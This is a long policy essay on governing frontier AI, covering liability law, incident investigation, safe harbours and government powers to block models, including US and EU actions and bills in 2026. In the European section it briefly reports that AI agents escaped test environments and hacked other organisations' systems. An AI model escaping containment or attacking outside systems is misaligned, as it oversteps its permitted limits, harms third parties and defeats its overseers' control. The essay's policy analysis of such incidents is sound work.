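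The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, is a stronger model for investigating AI incidents. It is independent of the FAA and can compel testimony and documents. US law also keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers may use the underlying facts. This is one way to handle the conflict between learning from an incident and punishing someone for it. An AI board with the same powers could have read Anthropic's logs without an invitation and questioned the partner that built the tests.

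The transportation board can't order changes. It sends recommendations to a separate agency, the FAA, which can ground aircraft, and the Secretary of Transportation must answer the board in writing within 90 days. An AI board could make equally good recommendations, but no US agency has comparable authority over AI models, so the board would have to address many of them to the developers themselves. Congress could at least require developers to reply in public and explain any recommendation they rejected. Plane crashes are hard to miss, but an AI incident such as a false tip that lands in a spam folder can go unnoticed, so Congress would also have to make sure that the board heard about incidents.

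## Can a duty of care replace the other components?

Under a duty of care, a court can make a developer pay for harm it carelessly caused, whereas a review board can only recommend changes. Injured people can sue without waiting for an official to notice the danger or write a rule about it. If the prospect of paying made developers careful enough, a legislature could keep the duty of care and drop much of the rest of the regime.

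### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove breach, causation and damage. Breach means that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Damage is an actual loss, such as an injury or destroyed property.

Suppose a user gets past the filter that nobody retested, makes the pathogen and infects several people. The victims can probably prove damage, and the skipped test is good evidence of breach. Causation is harder to prove, because the victims have to show that a second test would have found the gap, and the company may reply that the attacker could have got the same help from another model.

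The court does its work after the harm, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to act earlier. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the best level of care as the one that minimises

x + p(x)h,

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Suppose an attack would cause $200 million of harm, and a retest costing $0.5 million would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The retest prevents $2 million of expected harm, so a court that reasons this way would call it negligent to skip it. A company that skips it can expect to pay 2% of $200 million, or $4 million. A company that runs it spends $0.5 million and owes nothing, even if an attack still succeeds. The duty therefore leads the company to run the test, and nobody has to sue.

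However, a careful company pays nothing for the 1% risk that remains, so it has little reason to take that risk less often. In Shavell's analysis, negligence law leads to too much of a dangerous activity even when everyone takes proper care. A duty of care can make a developer test each model properly without giving it a reason to release fewer models.

### What the duty borrows and what it lends

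Courts do not have years of AI cases showing what a reasonable developer does, but they can look at the developer's safety framework, its competitors' frameworks and any industry standard. A developer's breach of its own written rule is strong evidence against it, but a framework that promises only "appropriate safeguards" provides very little.

US courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care but don't have to accept it as enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held that the tugs should have had them. AI developers therefore can't fully protect themselves by all adopting the same weak standard.

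The other components also supply evidence. An evaluation can show what the company knew, an audit can show which steps it skipped, and incident reports can show that the same failure had happened before. The history of medical devices suggests that this evidence helps injured people only if they can see it. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers in about 100 product categories report many problems in summary form, and it kept the 5.8 million reports out of its public database. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a study of 45 leading device firms, found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that additional hidden reports had no such effect.

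For the same reason, California's confidential incident reports may do little to help victims discover that they have a case. A court can order a company to hand over documents once a lawsuit is under way, but someone first has to know enough to sue.

A duty of care gives managers a reason to take safety documents seriously. A manager who receives a bad test result knows that a jury may later check whether the company had the result before release. The same prospect can discourage a company from keeping records unless the law requires them.

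Galasso and Luo also found that devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones. But the suits made firms about 40% less likely to introduce new products in the affected category during litigation, which typically lasted seven years. Product introductions recovered afterwards and did not decline in other categories. The suits therefore slowed innovation less broadly than is commonly claimed, but a seven-year slowdown would be a long time in AI.

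### Lawsuits or safety rules?

The standard comparison comes from the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a law journal the following year, identified four considerations:

- **Knowledge.** Liability has an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because each company can choose precautions that suit its circumstances.
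- **Ability to pay.** A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a harm that would bankrupt it many times over.
- **Chance of a suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to check careful companies too. Lawsuits are still expensive, and the estimates in Shavell's 2008 article suggest that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

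Developers know far more about their unreleased AI models than any regulator does, which mostly favours liability over regulation. But a government may know from secret information about biological weapons that a model is more dangerous than its developer believes, and it can then use a safety rule to correct the mistake without revealing the secret. For catastrophic harms, two problems with liability favour regulation. The damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed what any developer is worth, and investigators might never learn which model helped the attacker.

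Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this pattern. Courts deal with cases such as a neighbour's tree falling on a garage, while regulators set rules for explosives, drugs and dams. Most dangerous industries face both liability and regulation. A duty of care alone would be unusual for a technology that people fear could kill thousands.

### A developer worth less than the harm

Suppose a developer worth $2 billion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. A new filter would cost $40 million and halve the risk. Retesting all the safeguards on the final model would cost $1 million and remove a fifth of whatever risk remained. Each measure would prevent at least $100 million of expected harm, so a court would find the developer negligent if it omitted either one. Assume that victims always sue a negligent developer and win. A developer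 that takes both measures is not negligent, so it owes nothing even if the disaster happens.

If the developer could pay for the whole disaster, it would spend $41 million on both the retest and the filter, because doing nothing would bring expected damages of $1 billion. But it can lose only the $2 billion it has, so doing nothing costs it an expected $20 million, less than the price of the filter. Its cheapest option is to pay for the retest and skip the filter. The expected cost is then $17 million, made up of $1 million for the retest and a 0.8% chance of losing $2 billion.

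| Law | What the developer does | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Nothing | 1% | $1,000 million |
| Duty of care only | Retests the safeguards | 0.8% | $800 million |
| Rule requiring the filter | Installs the filter | 0.5% | $500 million |
| Both | Installs the filter and retests | 0.4% | $400 million |

The rule makes the developer install the expensive filter, and the duty makes it run the cheap retest, which the regulator didn't think to require. The two are substitutes here by the test for complements, because the duty prevents $200 million of expected harm without the rule and only $100 million with it. Having both is still safest. But if victims would win only one case in twenty, a developer that installed the filter and skipped the retest would expect to pay just $0.5 million in damages (0.5% of $2 billion, divided by 20). The retest costs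 $1 million, so the developer would skip it, and the duty would add nothing to the rule.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) reached the same kind of result with a more general model. In its numerical example, companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who couldn't tell them apart had to set one minimum for spending on care. Without liability, the best minimum was $86.12. If each company had $80,000 and faced a 90% chance of a suit, the best minimum fell to $70, because liability led most companies to spend more than that anyway. If each had $60,000 and faced a 50% chance, the best minimum stayed at $86.12, and liability didn't change any company's behaviour.

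Compulsory insurance could strengthen the duty. Suppose the $2 billion developer had to carry enough insurance to pay $10 billion in total, and the insurer based the premium on the precautions the developer took. Retesting alone would then cost the developer $81 million: $1 million for the retest and $80 million for the premium (0.8% of $10 billion). Retesting and installing the filter would cost $41 million, with no premium, because a developer that took both measures would owe no damages. But Shavell points out that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how much care is taken. An audit could give the insurer that information, so insurance is another reason to keep the audit.

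Money also can't fully compensate someone who has died, even if the developer can pay whatever a court orders. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone is inadequate when compensation is only partial, and that the best policy may combine it with safety rules.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

Even a rich company that victims always sue may take too little care if it can't predict the legal standard. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that a safety rule can correct this. An earlier version, a 1987 working paper, contrasts genetic engineering, where nobody yet knew what precautions courts would demand, with car accidents, where the standard was familiar. AI development is much closer to genetic engineering in this respect.

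In their model, a company chooses its precautions x to minimise

C(x) + R(x)A(x),

where C is the cost of the precautions, A is the expected harm, and R is the chance that a court will judge the precautions inadequate. More care saves the company money in two ways. It reduces the harm the company might have to pay for, and it makes a finding of negligence less likely.

Suppose a company's model will cause an expected $100 million of harm, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find its current care inadequate. Spending another $10 million on tests would reduce the expected harm to $85 million, so the tests would benefit society. If the standard of care is fairly predictable, the tests might also lower the chance of losing in court to 30%. The company's expected damages would then fall from $50 million to $25.5 million, so it would buy the tests. But if the standard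 is very unpredictable, the tests might lower that chance only to 49%. They would then save the company $8.35 million in expected damages, less than they cost, so it would skip them.

Suppose a regulator sets a minimum level of care that the company already exceeds. Before the rule, the company saw a 30% chance that a court would accept less than this minimum. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a court will never accept less than the rule requires, so the rule eliminates those lenient outcomes. The company's chance of losing rises to about 71% without the extra tests and 70% with them (0.5 ÷ 0.7 and 0.49 ÷ 0.7). The tests now save the company about $11.9 million, so it buys them.

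The duty alone would not have led the company to buy those tests, and neither would the rule, which it already met, so the two are complements for this decision. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when a legislature uses both, it should set the minimum below the ideal level of care, because liability will push companies above that minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed in a comment on the article that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

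The mechanism has two important limits. First, when the standard of care is only slightly uncertain, companies may take too much care to be sure of winning in court, and a safety rule then makes the excess worse. Second, courts must be free to demand more than the regulator did. If compliance with the rule is a complete defence, a company that meets the minimum has no legal reason to do more. Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance as a complete defence, but that later changed for some medical devices.

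### Medical devices after *Riegel v. Medtronic*

When Congress extended federal oversight of medical devices in 1976, it barred states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this bar protects manufacturers from many lawsuits over devices that have received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The protection covers claims of negligent design, testing and labelling to the extent that they go beyond the federal requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. The Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* explains that patients can still sue over devices that the FDA cleared through a lighter review because they resembled existing ones.

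The decision therefore removed most of the duty of care where regulation was strictest. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over these devices fell after 2008. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals for high-risk device types rose relative to low-risk types. They also found changes in how physicians treated patients, which suggested that some liability had moved from manufacturers to physicians.

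This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat of suits, but it doesn't show whether patients became less safe. The additional devices might have been useful products that companies had held back for fear of litigation, or riskier products that they would previously have improved before release.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) measured injuries after the opposite change, when the FDA stopped requiring clearance for some lower-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing. Manufacturers of these devices no longer had to pass a review, but they also lost the legal defence of having passed one. Annual reports of hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to similar devices. Deaths appear to have fallen too, but they were already so rare that this result is less certain.

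Two further findings support liability as the explanation. Small firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy, improved less than large ones. Safety also did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, but the makers of those devices had no such defence to lose. Rogers argues that liability can substitute for advance review, and this is the best evidence that a duty of care can replace another component.

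However, the result applies to familiar, fairly safe products. Rogers estimates that ending clearance was likely to increase the share of reported problems that were serious unless the device type had existed for about 63 years. Engineers know how ventilator tubing fails, but the most capable AI models may be only months old. Rogers found no consistent change in safety when the FDA moved riskier devices from its strictest review to the lighter one, which changed liability much less than ending clearance did.

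A legislature that bars private lawsuits because it trusts its regulator may also deprive that regulator of information. *Preemption and Regulatory Failure*, an article in the Pepperdine Law Review, argues that lawsuits exposed the medical device failures that led Congress to act in 1976.

### Childhood vaccines

The US vaccine injury law of 1986 is a stronger case for removing liability, because lawsuits had left companies little reason to keep making a vaccine that parents needed. Lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three US manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and the third estimated that its possible damages were 200 times its annual sales.

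Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each vaccine dose, to compensate people for certain injuries without proof of fault. Injured people must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer. They may reject its decision and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't claim that a safer design would have prevented the injury. The law also required doctors and manufacturers to report specified harms after vaccination, and the government opened a national reporting system in 1990.

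That system helped identify a dangerous product. A vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children, went on sale in 1998. By July 1999 the system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Federal health officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

Incident reporting and a public authority could therefore partly replace the threat of lawsuits. Congress had also given injured people another way to get compensation. The law's overall effect on safety is hard to measure because manufacturers and regulators made many other changes during the same years. But the example shows how much a legislature may have to set up before it can remove liability without serious loss. The US has no compensation fund or licensing agency for AI, and no reporting duty that covers most AI injuries.

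Vaccine makers received protection because vaccines benefit people who never pay for them and because companies were leaving the market. AI developers are competing to release models faster. A company that makes a free tool for finding software flaws might have a similar case for protection, but the case is weak for the industry as a whole.

### A liability cap that depends on safety

US law on oil spills uses both liability and safety rules, and connects them. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 normally caps a tanker owner's financial liability. *The Concept of Smart Mixes for Transboundary Environmental Harm* (van Erp, Faure and colleagues) explains that the owner can lose the cap if a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill. The owner can also lose it by failing to report the spill as the law requires.

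Suppose a spill would cause $500 million in damage and the cap is $100 million. For an owner who can pay, breaking the relevant safety rule could remove the cap and add $400 million to the bill, far more than an ordinary fine. This strengthens the penalty for breaking the rule and gives the court a clear test for when to impose it. The reporting condition similarly discourages owners from hiding a spill, because they risk losing the cap if they try.

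In *Riegel*, the manufacturer's protection depended mainly on having passed a review before sale. Under the oil law, the owner must also behave properly afterwards. The oil law's approach suits AI better because a developer may change a model's safeguards many times after an audit.

The arrangement still needs the other components. If officials never write safety rules, a ship owner can't lose the liability cap by breaking one. If nobody investigates the cause of a spill, victims may be unable to prove that a breach caused it. Owners must also show that they could pay up to the cap. A larger bill may bankrupt a small owner, though, so removing the cap has less effect on small owners.

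### The European Union's withdrawn directive

The European Commission had planned to link liability to its AI rules in a similar way. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who sued under national negligence laws. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the claimant proved that the provider had breached a relevant duty, such as certain ones in the AI Act, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the provider proved otherwise.

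The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made the documents required by the AI Act more useful in court and given companies another reason to comply with the Act. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Claimants can still sue under national negligence laws, but without the help the directive would have given them in proving causation, which is often the hardest part of a case against an AI developer.

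The case for withdrawal was that another law would serve much of the same purpose. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms from defective products. Its rules on disclosure and presumptions also help claimants. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works for AI.

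The overlap is only partial. The product directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job will usually have to rely on other law. A person injured by a defective system loses less from the withdrawal, because they may not have to prove negligence.

### Safety duties in exchange for protection from suits

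A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in June 2025 in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act. The bill would protect developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI tools, if the developers publish specified documents about how the models work and were designed to behave. It would not protect reckless developers. In California that year, state Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified their models. SB 813 did not pass in 2025.

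Supporters of a safe harbour reasonably argue that companies might accept audits voluntarily in return for one, which would help in states that can't pass an audit requirement. A safe harbour could also clarify what the law requires of developers, and so prevent the excessive caution that Kolstad and colleagues predict when a standard is slightly uncertain. Small developers might benefit most, because they can't afford long lawsuits.

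The danger is that developers will do only what the conditions require. If installing the $40 million filter gave the $2 billion developer complete immunity, it would no longer have any legal reason to spend $1 million on the retest. Skipping the retest would raise the chance of disaster from 0.4% to 0.5%, adding $100 million of expected harm to save the company $1 million. But if the law had previously contained only the duty of care, the same safe harbour could reduce the risk from 0.8% to 0.5%, as long as immunity was valuable enough to make the company buy the filter. For this developer it wouldn't be, because the duty alone cost it only $17 million. Companies that could pay larger damages would have more reason to buy the filter.

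Giving companies immunity in exchange for publishing a safety framework would remove a reason to take care without replacing it with an equally demanding check. Device manufacturers get immunity under *Riegel* only after a review that costs them an average of $75 million, according to a survey of mostly early-stage firms that Rogers cites. Publishing a framework is much cheaper and may not reduce the risk at all, particularly if the company chooses what the framework requires.

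An audit is a better condition for a safe harbour, but the protection would make a favourable report more valuable to the developer. The plants in Gujarat found lenient auditors even though the audit reports usually had few consequences. A developer that could avoid billions of dollars in damages would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. A legislature that offers this protection should therefore not let the developer choose its auditor.

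Courts could also treat a good audit as evidence of reasonable care, which victims could rebut by showing, for instance, that the developer hid a failed test. This would give the developer some benefit without letting it ignore dangers outside the auditor's checklist. Alternatively, the law could cap an audited developer's damages and remove the cap if the developer misled the auditor, broke its own framework or failed to report an incident. Losing the cap would matter little to a developer already facing damages greater than its assets, so the law would also have to require insurance well above the cap.

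## Can a government power to block models work alone?

A government power to block models depends on other parts of the regime. Officials need a way to find out which models are dangerous, and other people need a way to stop officials from using the power carelessly or for the wrong reasons. The power does have advantages over liability. Officials can order a developer to withdraw a model before any harm occurs, and a nearly bankrupt company has to obey just as a solvent one does, whereas damages mean little to a developer that could never pay them.

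Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. With good test results, officials block 4 of the 5 dangerous models (80%) and about 5 of the 95 safe ones (5%). With only news reports and the developers' assurances, they might block 2 of the dangerous models (40%) and 19 of the safe ones (20%). Officials have the same legal power in both cases, but without the tests they block half as many dangerous models and about four times as many safe ones.

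### How a voluntary US framework became a licence

In 2026 the United States came close to trying a stand-alone power to block AI models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the agencies also had to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access up to 30 days before release.

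The order made participation voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security argued that a compulsory licence would have needed statutory authority, and the order didn't invoke any. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the basic structure of a workable regime but regretted that it wasn't mandatory.

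Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days before. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the order in practice forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. Officials worried about the model's hacking abilities, and people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind the decision was. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

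Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this under pressure and said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, said the two cases confirmed its author's earlier prediction that the order would create an involuntary approval system.

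Developers now know that they could lose a model three days after releasing it without consulting the government, so they have a good reason to ask first, even if no official makes the framework compulsory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system.

The rules of this system are secret. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The article's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, foreign testing bodies would lose their chance to catch what US officials miss. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information,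 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The case for acting first and arguing later

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the developer loses control (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order to block the model a week later achieves very little. Officials may also know of a weakness in widely used software that they can't describe in public without helping attackers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government must be able to take a model down before the legal dispute begins, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

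Comparing costs often favours blocking a model quickly, without waiting for strong evidence. The June order kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Suppose a block of that length costs the public $500 million in lost use, and the attack officials fear would do $100 billion of damage. The block is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than half a percentage point.

But officials would need some evidence for the half a percentage point, because if they could just assume it, the same arithmetic could justify blocking almost any capable model. Testers can supply a better estimate. Bullock's main complaint about June is that the government seemed to be caught by surprise and improvised a response from legal powers not designed for AI, with no due process for Anthropic. On this view, the order could have been right even though the way the government reached it was a serious problem.

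Others doubted that safety was the real motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing. It suggested that officials might be punishing Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude. Without a written finding backed by an independent evaluator, outsiders had little basis for choosing between this account and the official one.

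The order may also have reduced the trust the government will need next time. Mowshowitz thinks the order permanently damaged relations with US allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. RANE warned that such restrictions could slow US companies and help their Chinese rivals. The complaint in Axios' *AI+ Government* was that the administration was intervening case by case without clear rules.

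An unpredictable power to block models can also discourage honest evaluation, much as a pause commitment can. A developer that shares a worrying test result early may have its product blocked without a hearing. But the threat of a sudden ban also brings developers into the voluntary framework, and nobody outside the process can yet tell which effect is stronger.

Limits on the power can even make it more effective, because an order that a court overturns doesn't block anything. The Just Security analysis predicted that courts would frustrate any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. There may also be a free speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing regime regardless. Export control law is also poorly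 suited to the danger. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so an American attacker lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic withdrew it from everyone.

### Europe's power and where its information comes from

The European Commission has the power to block models under published rules. Since August it has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, which gives it some ability to gather information as well as act.

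The European Commission may soon open its first big cases. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

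The Commission has strong powers, but it appears to have learned of these incidents from the companies. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's cases until the company searched its own records, and a right to demand documents is little use to officials who don't know there is anything to ask about. The Commission also faces the conflict US aviation had between punishing mistakes and learning from them, because heavy fines could discourage other developers from searching their records.

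Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's powers. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers these tests, because the developers meant the exercises to be sealed off, but the agents attacked real organisations. The exemption is a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale when it was tested. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but it might have no right to examine the tests in which the danger first appeared.

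Europe's approach is much slower. The US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch, while the reported European investigations would begin about five months after the hacking incidents came to light in July, too late to help against an attack already under way. The comparison is slightly unfair because an investigation isn't an emergency order. In Europe, though, the companies know which law applies and can answer the Commission's questions before it decides anything.

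### Two bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its weakness was nearly the opposite of the June order's. It was strong on information, and would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the authority to grant and revoke auditors' licences and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock thinks this would have improved on California's law, under which the developer xAI complies by publishing a cursory document.

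But Bullock found it unclear what would happen after an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. The agency could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. A developer that hired an auditor and withheld no records might still be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act and added the consequence it had lacked. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer would get an expedited hearing at which the government carried the burden of proof. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

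The Secretary could stop a dangerous model at a small developer, but the bill's other components don't ensure that the Secretary would hear of it. The largest developers, about five companies, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would have to refer imminent dangers to the government within 72 hours. Smaller developers would have to report incidents, but no official would have to pass those reports on to the Secretary, and the Secretary would not have to act on them. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents. Unless further regulations require more, an incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

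FRONTIER also drops the June draft's whistleblower protections and its funding for the new office that would run the system. On Bullock's reading, losing the whistleblower protections matters less than it might seem, because they covered only employees who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws already protect. Reports of legal but dangerous projects would be more useful to officials with a blocking power, but neither version would have protected employees who made them.

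The bill would make Commerce the only part of the federal government that could restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, and would bind even the president. That would prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but it would also leave decisions about these restrictions to one official, the Commerce Secretary. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

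### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms. Both bills would let the government block a model only when the potential harm is very large, so they differ mainly in who decides and how good the evidence is likely to be.

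| Component | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who blocks a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Size of harm | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Source of harm | Any that meets the definition of catastrophic risk | A bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control |
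| Check on the decision | Expedited hearing after a provisional order; time limits | The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Evaluators | Licensed, for the largest developers | Self-certified and registered with Commerce |
| Duty to warn officials | Within 72 hours, for the largest developers' evaluators | Within 72 hours, for evaluators |
| State laws displaced | Disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting | The same three, and any state power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

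Critics objected most to the combination of weak evaluators and a demanding court. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That arrangement had already gone badly with Gujarat's pollution auditors. Bullock had predicted that Illinois's audits would deteriorate for this reason, and made the same objection to Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim. Commerce would have to prove its case to a judge who owed it no deference. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator might be the only person who could show officials what was happening inside a company, so a lenient one would leave Commerce with little evidence for its petition.

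Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft told the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it also closed off the states' powers. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

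In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. Cimino also argued that courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino said the harm thresholds came directly from California law but should probably be reviewed.

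After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Even Hashim, who thinks the draft put business interests before safety, attributes the draft to the company's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". Hashim also considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

Mowshowitz replies to the workplace comparison that a court can restrain an imminent workplace danger immediately, without first notifying the employer, and hear arguments afterwards. A similar rule for AI would address much of Cimino's concern about abuse without leaving the model available while lawyers prepare. FRONTIER comes closer to this with its provisional order and quick hearing. A law could let the Commerce Department block a model immediately but require the department to convince a judge within, say,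 two weeks.

Cimino promised to revise the section on state law to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Cimino also said the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December.

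### Which parts of Amodei's package need the others?

The company's chief executive went much further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, with disclosure of serious incidents;
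- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and a government power to block models;
- evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build later ones, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people;
- some control over how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

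This package would let the government block internal training and use of a model, as well as its release, over any "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wanted each decision to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This power is broader than the one in the leaked draft, and the government would have far more information to base its decisions on. But the proposal is an outline, and much would depend on how a bill defined unacceptable risk.

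The risk assessments could do some good alone, as the disclosure duties in state law already do, though each company would be assessing itself. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to distort its assessments. Anthropic has already begun working with some, and Amodei says a White House accord advocated similar steps for the industry. Like auditors, embedded evaluators can't block a model themselves, so they depend on the government's power to do so, or at least on an official who has to consider their findings.

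Of these measures, the waiting period depends most on the others. Nobody outside a company can see whether its newest model is helping to design the next one, so the rule would be nearly impossible to enforce without embedded evaluators. It also needs tests that can show when a model has "significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessors, and, like a pause, it needs to bind every developer.

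Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. The gap is unsurprising when Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

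Controlling the industry's overall pace would be harder still. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to enforce it, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. A simple limit could fail just because acceleration is hard to measure. METR's figures for Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether the company met a legal limit of 1.5 would have depended on the method used.

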